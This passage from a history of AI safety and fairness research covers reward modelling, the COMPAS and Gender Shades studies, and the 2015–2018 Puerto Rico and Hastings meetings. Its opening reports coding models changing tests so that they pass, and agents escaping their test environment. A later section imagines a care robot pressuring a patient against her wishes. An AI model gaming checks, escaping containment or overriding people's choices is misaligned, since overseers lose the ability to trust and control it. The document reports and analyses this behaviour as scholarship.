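Ten years later, none of the five problems has a general solution. Scalable oversight has probably had the most practical success. The 2016 paper suggested training a model to predict rewards so that people wouldn't have to judge every action, and developers now routinely train language models this way, using human ratings. The method depends on raters telling a good answer from one that only looks good, which is harder when the work is long or specialised. The system can also learn to exploit errors in the predicted rewards. Reward hacking remains common enough that coding models have sometimes passed a test by changing the test instead of fixing the program.

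Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review showed that researchers studied distributional shift a great deal. General-purpose models have made it harder to say which situations count as new, because their users may ask for almost anything.

Safe exploration and side effects have changed the most. In 2016 the typical example was an agent in a video game, where a bad experiment would lose a few points. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting an agent explore freely within limits where people could undo any damage. An isolated test environment is supposed to provide such limits, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs before the Hugging Face breach. Companies now have to keep agents from escaping as well as teach them not to cause damage.

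Researchers still use the five problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains them with the same example of a cleaning robot, and adds that a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on whole systems. By 2024, the institutes that had continued to study I. J. Good's question of how to control an ultraintelligent machine were leaving technical research. The Future of Humanity Institute closed that April, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to communications and policy that year.

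## Research on fairness and accountability

Fairness researchers start from the people a system is used on, whereas Amodei and colleagues started from what its designer intended. In May 2016, a month before the "Concrete Problems" paper appeared, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that a program used in American courts was biased against black defendants. Lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists had already been working on such cases, mostly separately.

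### Law, data mining and the study of technology

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a disadvantage, such as requiring a school diploma for a job that doesn't need one. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the business needs it. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that a program trained on past decisions can reproduce old prejudice without anyone intending it. They worried that courts might accept the program as a business necessity because it predicts well.

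By 2008, computer scientists in Pisa were studying discrimination as a data-mining problem. Deleting race from the data often achieves little, because a postcode can be a close proxy for it. They therefore looked for ways to detect the discriminatory patterns that remained.

The third group came from science and technology studies, in which sociologists, historians and philosophers examine how technology and society shape each other. In a 1980 essay, Langdon Winner argued that the design of a machine or a bridge can give some people power over others. Brey (1998) complained that writers on computer ethics took the design of computer systems for granted and asked only how people should use or regulate them.

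Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum were exceptions. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), they called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. From actual cases they drew three categories, shown here with simpler examples:

- Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes. The program that learned from past salaries to offer women less has this bias.
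- Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools. If a small screen shows care agencies alphabetically, those near the end of the alphabet lose business.
- Emergent bias arises in use, often because the users differ from those the designer expected. A robot that displays written instructions may go to a patient who can't read them.

Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted people to judge computer systems by their freedom from bias as well as by their reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

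### From advertisements to a conference

Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's software, but they can test it. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 names on two websites that carried Google ads. Some ads offered public records under headings such as "Trevon Jones, Arrested?". For first names given mostly to black babies, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, the ads suggested an arrest in 81 to 86% of searches on one site and 92 to 95% on the other. For names such as Geoffrey and Emma, the figures were 23 to 29% and 0 to 60%.

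The differences for these names were unusually large. Over the whole sample on the busier site, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for that name. Sweeney couldn't establish the cause from outside the companies. The advertiser might have chosen the wording for each name, or Google's software might have learned which wording attracted clicks. In either case, an employer who searched for a job applicant would see the same ad.

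In 2014 Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, known as FATML, at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. The workshop became annual, and people from this circle then helped start a separate conference, which first met in New York in February 2018, the same month as the first AIES conference. It later joined the ACM and took the name FAccT. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that injustice and tangible harms have remained central to the papers at FAccT and AIES.

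### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica investigated COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program made by Northpointe. It produces scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race isn't one of the questions. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe disclosed some of the factors but kept the calculation secret.

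ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the test. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 matches. They counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as "higher risk". After removing people whose records covered too short a period, they had 7,214 defendants.

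| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score among those who didn't reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk score among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its accusation on the first two rows. It also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later conduct.

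Northpointe based its defence on the last row, which shows that a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. The company called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

The two measures are easy to confuse. The same 805 people are 45% of the black defendants who didn't reoffend and 37% of the black defendants with higher-risk scores. Even ProPublica, in its published answer to Northpointe, mistakenly described the 45% as a share of higher-risk defendants.

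The data had another problem. ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of records if they hadn't reoffended, but kept them if they had. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. Fixing the error changes the last row of the table but barely changes the error rates in the first two, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A more serious problem is that both sides relied on arrest records, and an arrest isn't the same as a crime. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black defendants will have higher recorded reoffending rates even where their behaviour is the same.

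### Why the score couldn't pass both tests

Imagine two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 30 will. A score puts everyone into a high-risk or a low-risk category. It is equally well calibrated for both groups, because in each group 60% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people reoffend. Only one division of each group fits these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
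|---|---|---|
| High risk | 75 people: 45 reoffend, 30 don't | 25 people: 15 reoffend, 10 don't |
| Low risk | 25 people: 5 reoffend, 20 don't | 75 people: 15 reoffend, 60 don't |
| False positive rate (non-reoffenders labelled high risk) | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders labelled low risk) | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

If the court changes the labels in group A until its error rates match group B's, about 7 of group A's 50 non-reoffenders and 25 of its 50 reoffenders will be labeled high-risk. Of the people with that label, 78% in group A will reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, so the same label indicates a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

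Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into an equation. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its high-risk people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9 = 0.6, as in the table. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, the group with the larger p must have the larger FPR, unless the score produces no false positives or identifies no reoffenders. In the Broward County data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a threshold of 7.

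In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem for scores with any number of levels. Their three fairness conditions were calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases nearly holds. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so a court would face the same constraint without software.

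Each test has good arguments for it. If a score isn't calibrated, a judge has a reason to read the same number differently depending on the defendant's race. But if error rates differ, some people who will never reoffend are more likely to be labeled high-risk because of their group. Chouldechova shows how this leads to unequal punishment. If a high-risk label added ten months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in group A would serve six extra months on average, and those in group B about one and a half. The disparity would matter less, or differently, if the label led to drug treatment instead of prison.

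Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which test to prefer, and more mathematics could not settle the question. Developers who choose different tests will build the kind of incompatible systems Mittelstadt warned about.

### Gender Shades

Other researchers studied whether products work equally well for everyone. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. About 80% of the people in one existing test set and 86% in another had lighter skin, so the pair assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their many women legislators and their range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the pair grouped as lighter or darker.

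These were the shares of faces that each program got wrong in April and May 2017:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that reported only the first row could make its product look ready for general use. Reporting one figure for women and another for people with darker skin would also have hidden how badly the programs did on darker-skinned women.

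The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether image quality explained the result by looking at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the legislators' skin types varied most. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody in the other groups. Image quality therefore can't fully explain the gap, though skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data, which the companies hadn't disclosed.

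When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. The photographs were the same, so the companies' systems may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. Amazon's system, which the first study hadn't covered, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group.

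### From metrics to institutions

A more accurate face classifier can still do harm if the police use it to track protesters. By 2019 many people in the field thought that measuring a program's fairness left out too much. Selbst and four co-authors, from computer science, law and social science, presented *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* at that year's conference. Abstraction is the programmer's habit of treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They described five "abstraction traps", which a court's risk score can illustrate:

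- Framing: researchers check the score but not what judges do with it. Judges might overrule a high score more often for white defendants.
- Portability: someone takes a tool made for one setting and uses it in another, such as a bail score at sentencing.
- Formalism: a formula stands in for the whole meaning of fairness, which also includes a defendant's chance to contest the evidence.
- Ripple effect: designers forget that people change their behaviour around a new tool. A judge who fears blame may stop releasing anyone with a high score.
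- Solutionism: nobody asks whether the problem needs software. A court might do more about missed hearings by paying for transport than by predicting who will miss them.

Selbst and colleagues identified the framing trap through science and technology studies. Dobbe, drawing on system safety, makes much the same objection to AI safety research.

The AI Now Institute based policy recommendations on this argument. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University in 2017, after a symposium the year before. Its 2017 report recommended that public agencies in criminal justice, health, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems that outsiders can't examine. COMPAS, whose calculation is secret, would be an obvious example. The institute's *Discriminating Systems* (2019) linked bias in AI products to the small number of women and black people who build them, a problem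 engineers can't fix by adjusting a threshold.

### The 2020 dispute at Google

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, later led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models, with Emily Bender and other colleagues. They argued that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people who suffer the environmental harm often benefit least from the models. They also argued that text collected from the internet over-represents people with the time and freedom to post there, and that there is too much of it for anyone to check or document properly. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning, though readers tend to find meaning in its output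 anyway.

The claim about meaning was always controversial, and it has become harder to defend as language models have improved. The arguments about cost and undocumented data don't depend on it.

Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked them to explain the decision and say who had made it, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. By then Google had fired Mitchell, saying that she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

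At least one of the two accounts of the departure is incomplete, but nobody disputes that managers tried to stop the company's ethics researchers from publishing under its name. Many in the field concluded that a company can't be relied on to fund criticism of its main products. Other cases support this conclusion. Asaro notes in Public Seminar, for example, that Microsoft created AI ethics groups in 2017 and disbanded them in 2023. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works outside the large technology companies.

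### Can engineers use the criticism?

Some engineers complain that they can't do much with this work, a complaint Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". Criticism of whole social systems leads to recommendations that are hard to formalise, and an engineer may not know what to change in a model or its training in response to a call for "justice" or "inclusivity".

The complaint leaves out a good deal of practical work. Buolamwini and Gebru asked companies to publish error rates for each group and to let customers adjust the threshold at which a program decides. Gebru and Mitchell also helped develop standard documents that describe a dataset or model, including its purpose and how well it works for different people. Friedman's answer to biased design was value sensitive design. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* explains that designers using this method go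 repeatedly through a conceptual, an empirical and a technical phase. For the home-care robot, they might list everyone it affects, ask patients how often they would tolerate a second request, and build that limit into the software.

In response to the rest of the complaint, critics say that engineers are often the wrong people to ask. San Francisco stopped its police from using facial recognition in 2019 by passing a law, which required no change to any model. Demanding that every recommendation fit into the training process is an example of the framing trap.

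This reply is fair but incomplete, because some systems will go into use and someone will have to choose a threshold. A developer can't use arguments about power to decide whether to accept the 60% false positive rate in group A for the sake of calibrated scores, though those arguments do give her a reason not to make the choice alone.

### The robot and its other patients

The home-care robot learned from the records of earlier patients, so a fairness researcher would want to know who those patients were. If few had strong accents or slurred speech, an average success rate would hide how often the robot misunderstands such patients. The records may also reflect nurses pressing some patients harder than others, which the robot could learn to do too.

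The researcher would also compare the robot's mistakes across groups. Suppose it labels each refusal "probably confused" or "probably deliberate", and presses only the patients it considers confused. Suppose also that confusion explains 50% of refusals among patients over 75 and 30% among younger ones, and that the robot's labels are as well calibrated as the risk score in the example. As in that example, the error rates would be 60% and 14%: the robot would press 60% of the clear-headed older patients who refuse and 14% of the younger ones. The woman with the heart tablet is 79, so if she is refusing because she has noticed that it is the wrong one, she is in the group more likely to be pressed by mistake.

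The care agency may send robots to patients on public funding and nurses to those who can pay. If so, the robot could have equal error rates across its patients and the larger inequality would remain. The researcher would also ask whether the patient agreed to have a robot and could still choose a nurse. The robot records each refusal, and a doctor or an insurer might later read "refused" as a sign that she is careless about her health. She would need a way to see that entry and explain that she refused because the pharmacy had sent the wrong tablet.

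## The first meetings between the disciplines, 2015 to 2018

By the end of 2014, safety engineers, machine ethicists, existential-risk researchers and fairness researchers were studying how machines go wrong, but few knew researchers in the other groups. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation focused on large-scale risks from technology, brought some of them together in Puerto Rico.

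### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute didn't announce its Puerto Rico meeting until it was over, according to the forum post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. It kept journalists out, and participants agreed not to share one another's remarks without permission. The aim was to bring leading builders of AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to find promising research directions, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The scientific committee's eleven members included Stuart Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had been on that panel, but both were on the programme in Puerto Rico.

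After a morning of overview talks, there were four long sessions:

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Optimizing the economic impact of AI | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne |
| Creating human-level AI: how and when? | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell |
| Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff, David Vladeck |

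Half of the sessions were about machines that didn't exist. The session on law and ethics covered liability, crime and military systems, but its organisers didn't list discrimination among the questions. On liability, they pointed out that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than be thanked for the lives saved.

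The AI researchers at the meeting considered it unusually broad. Wallach, who also attended, thought it was narrow, noting how few participants worked in machine ethics, engineering ethics, resilience engineering, joint cognitive systems or the study of "normal accidents". He suggested that the organisers either knew little about these fields or didn't consider the work a high priority.

Wallach isn't a neutral witness, since he had co-written the standard survey of machine ethics and later won a grant by arguing that the fields were isolated. He also described himself, in Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), as a "friendly skeptic" about the more futuristic worries. But his account can be checked against the organisers' records. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains short biographies of 77 participants. At least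 a dozen of them worked for, or had founded, one of three existential-risk institutes: Bostrom's at Oxford, MIRI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. No biography mentions engineering ethics, resilience engineering or the study of accidents. Each is only a paragraph long and could omit a secondary interest, but a specialist in accidents would probably have mentioned that work.

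The biographies also help a little in choosing between Wallach's two explanations, ignorance and low priority. The organisers must have known something about machine ethics, because they invited Wallach, whose biography describes the field, and James Moor, who had sorted ethical machines into four classes. Neither man appears among the speakers or named panellists, so low priority is the better explanation for machine ethics. For resilience engineering, the guest list fits both explanations equally well.

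### Musk's ten million dollars

Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Wallach says Musk committed the money during the meeting, while Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also took an interest in the programme, says he announced it afterwards. Both could be true if he told the participants first. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

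The institute then invited proposals. Communications of the ACM listed the eligible fields as computer science, AI, machine learning, public policy, law, ethics, economics, and education or outreach. Safety engineering was not listed, though a safety engineer could have applied under one of the other headings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) reports about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, and the institute asked roughly the strongest quarter for full proposals. It eventually gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

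Several of the funded projects were about AGI or superintelligence. One team would build toy models of agents that don't resist correction by their programmers, and another would study how a machine could trust its own modifications. But the list was more varied than Wallach's account of the meeting might suggest. One project planned to teach planning programs to respect social norms, which is close to machine ethics. Another would use fault trees, a standard tool of safety engineering, to trace how people might build a dangerous superintelligence. Futurism's *Elon Musk-Backed Future of Life Institute Gives Out $7 Million* mentions Manuela Veloso's project on AI systems that explain their decisions and Heather Roff's on human control of weapons.

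When the Future of Life Institute (2015) announced the awards, it quoted its president, Max Tegmark, who objected that the "Terminator scenario" distracted people from the real issues. Machine ethicists soon made the same complaint about research on superintelligence.

The institute also funded Wallach's attempt to fill the gap he had noticed. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists recommended grants of $180,000 for his workshops and $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. Wallach's grant is some evidence that the organisers had overlooked the other fields and were willing to learn about them once somebody asked. But the grant was less than 3% of the first round, so they can't have thought the matter very urgent. The list of winners doesn't show whether safety engineers applied and were rejected or never applied.

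### The Hastings workshops

Wallach wrote the proposal with Russell and Selman, and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, joined them as a fourth chair. The Hastings Center ran three two-day workshops of 20 to 25 people each. The project began in autumn 2015, though Russell dates the first workshop to April 2016. The last workshop took place in spring 2018.

Wallach's report lists 50 participants, of whom only nine had also been in Puerto Rico. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, was on the list with David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, and Deborah Johnson, who wrote the 1985 textbook on computer ethics. Others included the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Colin Allen and Selmer Bringsjord from machine ethics. The workshops succeeded in bringing people from these fields together. But each speaker could explain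 only the key ideas of a field, and the chairs found it hard to go far into technical problems with people who didn't build AI systems.

David Roscoe, who chairs the Hastings Center's advisory council and called himself the only layperson in the room, noticed another division, between people who built AI and people who worried about its effects. The two groups were respectful to each other, but those who worried feared that they would have to trust the builders to make the right decisions for everyone.

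According to the final report, participants disagreed throughout the workshops about whether to concentrate on AGI or on present systems, whether work on present systems would make AGI safer, and whether value alignment or machine ethics was the better approach.

### AGI or the systems people already have

A large share of the participants worked mainly on preventing harm from AGI. The rest thought AGI was unlikely, or too far off to deserve much attention for another 10 or 20 years, and a few worried that talking about it would frighten the public and reduce support for the field. Russell asked whether they would want to start work now even if there were only a 10% chance of superintelligence within fifty years. Everyone in the workshop agreed they shouldn't dismiss the possibility.

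The agreement didn't settle much, because Russell had asked only whether to begin, and the participants disagreed about how much to spend. In her essay for the report, Shannon Vallor gives a stronger version of the argument, which many value alignment researchers accept. In this version, people would act at once if an asteroid had a 1% chance of hitting the Earth this century, so they should also act on a 1% chance of AGI. Astronomers, however, can calculate an asteroid's path and say what would deflect it. The comparison works only if research done now would still be useful when AGI arrives, and the participants disagreed about that as well.

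Some people working on AGI thought that safety work on ordinary systems would be of little use. They argued that a superintelligence could get around any mechanism that stood between it and its goals, so the only protection would be to give it the right goals. Their critics replied that nobody could know what a superintelligence would be like, and that it would probably develop from whatever solved nearer-term problems. For example, if nobody could explain the decisions of deep-learning systems, people might have to reject those systems for critical uses, and AGI would then be built on something else.

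As the critics expected, the most capable systems of 2026 developed out of commercial products, and developers control them with methods they first tried on weaker models. But the critics' example was wrong, because companies deployed deep learning without waiting for an explanation of how it reaches its decisions.

The two sides would want different things in the case of the patient who refuses her heart tablet. A machine ethicist would want to fix this robot, since the patient is at risk this morning. If the maker limits the robot to one repeat request, that largely solves her problem, but it teaches researchers nothing about a system clever enough to get around the limit. An AGI researcher might use the same robot as a small model of a machine that has a reason to ignore people's objections. A proof that such a machine would accept correction could matter a great deal one day, but it wouldn't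 help the patient if the pharmacy had sent the wrong tablet. Both projects are reasonable, and Vallor concludes that they needn't compete as long as there is enough money and talent for both, though she admits that this condition is hard to meet.

The chairs also noticed that some researchers had begun to say "provably beneficial AI" instead of "safe" or "controllable" AI, partly because the older words implied that AI was dangerous and might discourage people from funding it. Donald Michie had made a similar change to his plans for the Lake Como meeting in 1972.

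### Preferences or moral concepts

Vallor's essay sets out the dispute between value alignment and machine ethics, which took up most of the second workshop. The AI researchers listened to the ethicists but doubted they had much to offer and felt they overcomplicated things. The ethicists found the AI researchers somewhat naive. Vallor is an ethicist, but she gives the other side's replies, and Russell made his own case in a separate essay.

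Value alignment researchers describe a machine's task in terms of rewards, utilities and preferences. Vallor points out that these terms have no moral content and would describe an evil agent just as well. Machine ethicists want the machine to use concepts such as rights, duties and justice, and they think reducing these to preferences loses what matters. For instance, respect for autonomy often outweighs safety; otherwise, the authorities could lock anyone in a padded room for her own protection. Yet most people accept seat-belt laws, which put safety first. No formula determines which value should take priority, though people can usually give reasons for their answer.

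The case of the patient gives the best argument for preferences. The principle that a competent adult may refuse treatment is sound, but a robot that knew only the principle couldn't tell whether this patient understands what she is refusing. Russell points out that a machine watching a chess player blunder shouldn't conclude that the player wanted to lose. Similarly, a patient who has mistaken the day still wants her medicine, and a robot that has learned this about her can tell her what day it is.

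The best argument for moral concepts comes from Russell's own essay. He worries that a machine could satisfy people's preferences by changing them. He thinks social media companies' algorithms have already done this by pushing users towards extreme opinions to make their clicks more predictable. Suppose the robot asks the patient every ten minutes for a month to take her tablet, until she no longer minds and swallows whatever it brings. She now gets what she prefers, but most people would still say that the robot had wronged her, and they would explain why in terms of consent or respect.

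A value alignment researcher could answer that the robot did violate a preference, because the patient would have objected a month ago. The researcher would then have to explain why her earlier preference should count for more than her present one. Russell raises a related difficulty using Kahneman's distinction between the self that has an experience and the self that remembers it. The patient may hate the side effects all day and be glad next year that she put up with them. Russell also asks whether machines should ignore preferences that come from envy or malice. More data about what people prefer won't answer these moral questions.

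So the ethicists seem to be right that somebody has to use moral concepts, but it need not be the robot. Its maker could decide, on moral grounds, that the robot may repeat a request only once, and then let it learn everything else from the patient. This would satisfy some machine ethicists, though not those who think only a machine with moral reasoning of its own can be reliably safe.

### Copying good behaviour or knowing the reasons for it

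Value alignment researchers favoured inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on observing people. Vallor objects that people do many things that are neither safe nor kind, so someone has to choose whose behaviour the machine learns from. A home-care robot, for example, might learn from nurses who coax their patients or from nurses who bully them.

She also argues that a machine could watch only good people and still not learn why their actions are right. She borrows from Socrates the idea that good people do certain things because those things are right, rather than making them right by doing them. Someone who knows the reasons for an action can explain it, answer for it, settle conflicts with others and learn from moral mistakes, but a machine that has learned only the pattern can do none of this.

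Russell replies with a story in which Alice and Bob each give a dollar to a homeless mother. Alice gives by reflex, while Bob is moved by the mother's situation and considers what would help most. A person might reasonably admire Bob more, but if Alice and Bob are machines without conscious experience, Russell sees no moral difference between them. He reasons that people build machines for the consequences, so the computation inside doesn't matter if the consequences are identical.

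Two robots might both accept the patient's refusal this morning, one because it copies experienced nurses and the other because it works out that she may know something it doesn't. Russell is surely right that she is equally well off with either, but the consequences may later differ. If none of the nurses ever dealt with a wrong tablet, the first robot has nothing to copy when one turns up, while the second robot's reason still applies. The nurse who reviews the case will also want to know why the robot stopped asking, and "nurses usually stop" is a poor answer. These are good arguments for robots that act on reasons, but they appeal to consequences, so Russell could accept them without giving up his position.

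Vallor's objection is also stronger against a robot that only watches than against the uncertain robot Russell had in mind. Russell's robot would ask the patient why she was refusing and call the nurse if she stayed silent.

Vallor is just as critical of machines that reason from rules. Nobody can list in advance every exception to a rule against lying, such as lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. If the rules conflict, no higher rule determines which comes first. The patient might ask the robot not to tell anyone that she refused a dose, which would set a rule to respect her privacy against a rule to report missed doses. A human nurse would negotiate, perhaps by offering to speak to the pharmacist but not the daughter. A robot with only the two rules would pick one arbitrarily or do nothing.

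Many machine ethicists therefore favour a hybrid, which starts with simple rules and good examples and gradually develops judgement, much as Aristotle thought people acquire virtue. Value alignment researchers object, with good reason, that a machine with its own moral judgement could revise it and come to disagree with the people it serves. After careful thought, the robot might conclude that the patient's health matters more than her wishes, and pressure her, believing this was right. A robot that remains unsure what she values is safer in that respect.

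Since 2018, language models have made the dispute less clear-cut. Developers train them on human judgements, as the value alignment researchers proposed, and the models can discuss duties and rights at length, as the machine ethicists wanted. It is often unclear whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its behaviour, so Vallor's question about what a machine has actually learned is still worth asking.

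### What came of the meetings

The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) called a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. The meeting produced 23 principles for the development of AI. Under one of them, headed "Value Alignment", designers should make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems align with human values. Wallach had hoped to combine value alignment with machine ethics, but this principle covers only value alignment, since a machine could comply with it without any moral reasoning. In September 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the Asilomar principles, which had no legal force but was more support than most statements by researchers receive.

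The clearest institutional result was the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM, played a leading part in proposing and organising it. She had served on the Puerto Rico committee and attended all three Hastings workshops. AAAI and ACM sponsored the first conference, which took place in New Orleans in 2018 and included 62 papers on AI and its connections with law, economics and philosophy. It gave researchers from these fields a regular place to publish peer-reviewed work together, which the workshops couldn't provide.

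John Havens, who directed the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, said he learned a great deal about the technical and legal side of the subject at the first workshop. He also met LeCun and Anja Kaspersen there, when Kaspersen was at the World Economic Forum. A long discussion about children and AI at the third workshop helped inspire a joint project by UNICEF and the Forum.

It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the workshops. Wallach calls them "seminal" in his report but also concedes, more convincingly, that their influence is impossible to measure. Before the workshops began, Rossi had been president of the main international AI conference, Havens already had his job at the IEEE, and Russell's group had worked out its basic approach to value alignment. Russell says that the discussions helped him refine that approach and showed him how much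 it depended on social science, particularly on how to weigh the preferences of many people and how to learn from people who aren't rational. The workshops didn't produce a joint research programme, and AI safety researchers didn't adopt the safety case until 2024, even though Woods had attended.

### The missing subject

According to Wallach, algorithmic bias and transparency received little or no attention in Puerto Rico or at the first Hastings workshop, but both became central within two years. Veloso's grant shows that transparency received at least some attention in 2015. Friedman and Nissenbaum had already published their categories of biased computer systems in 1996, and Sweeney had published her study of advertisements in 2013. Neither meeting's list of participants includes any of these three, or Barocas or Hardt, who started the fairness workshops. ProPublica's report on COMPAS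 appeared in May 2016, a month after the first workshop by Russell's dating, and may have done more than any meeting to change what AI researchers considered urgent.

The Hastings participants discussed bias early on, but by the time they had caught up with the subject, they saw less need to take part. They omitted it from their final report because groups such as AI Now were covering it in depth. This was a sensible division of labour, but it meant that people who had set out to connect isolated fields left the main subject of AI ethics to other groups.

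The two groups also increasingly disagreed about how to respond. Roscoe reports that all the Hastings participants readily agreed that the AI community should lead the work on safety, bias and transparency, and that this would be more effective than immediately trying to pass rigid laws. AI Now, by contrast, had already called on public agencies to stop using "black box" systems.

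## Standards bodies

Practitioners write technical standards, and governments may later give them legal effect. Standards therefore lie between the leadership by the AI community that the Hastings participants wanted and the public restrictions that AI Now called for. Wallach's report classes standards as "soft governance", along with laboratory practices and insurance policies, and recommends new laws mainly where softer measures are not enough.

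For people on standards committees, a product or an organisation fails if it doesn't meet a written requirement. An inspector can check this without knowing any moral philosophy. But the check is only as good as the requirement, so it matters a great deal who writes the requirement.

### How a committee writes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private federation of national standards bodies, one per country. A member proposes a standard, and work begins if enough other members vote for it and promise to send experts. The experts form a working group, write a draft and send it to the full committee. Anyone who objects must identify the clause and propose new wording, and the group records how it handled each comment.

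National bodies then consult the public in their own countries and vote on a near-final draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The whole process commonly takes about three years, and the committee reviews the standard at least every five years.

Committees aim for consensus rather than unanimity. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest. A determined minority can therefore delay a draft for a long time, and vague wording is one way to win its support. At the IEEE, an engineering society, individuals or companies vote instead of countries, and a standard needs 75% approval.

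### How a voluntary document gains force

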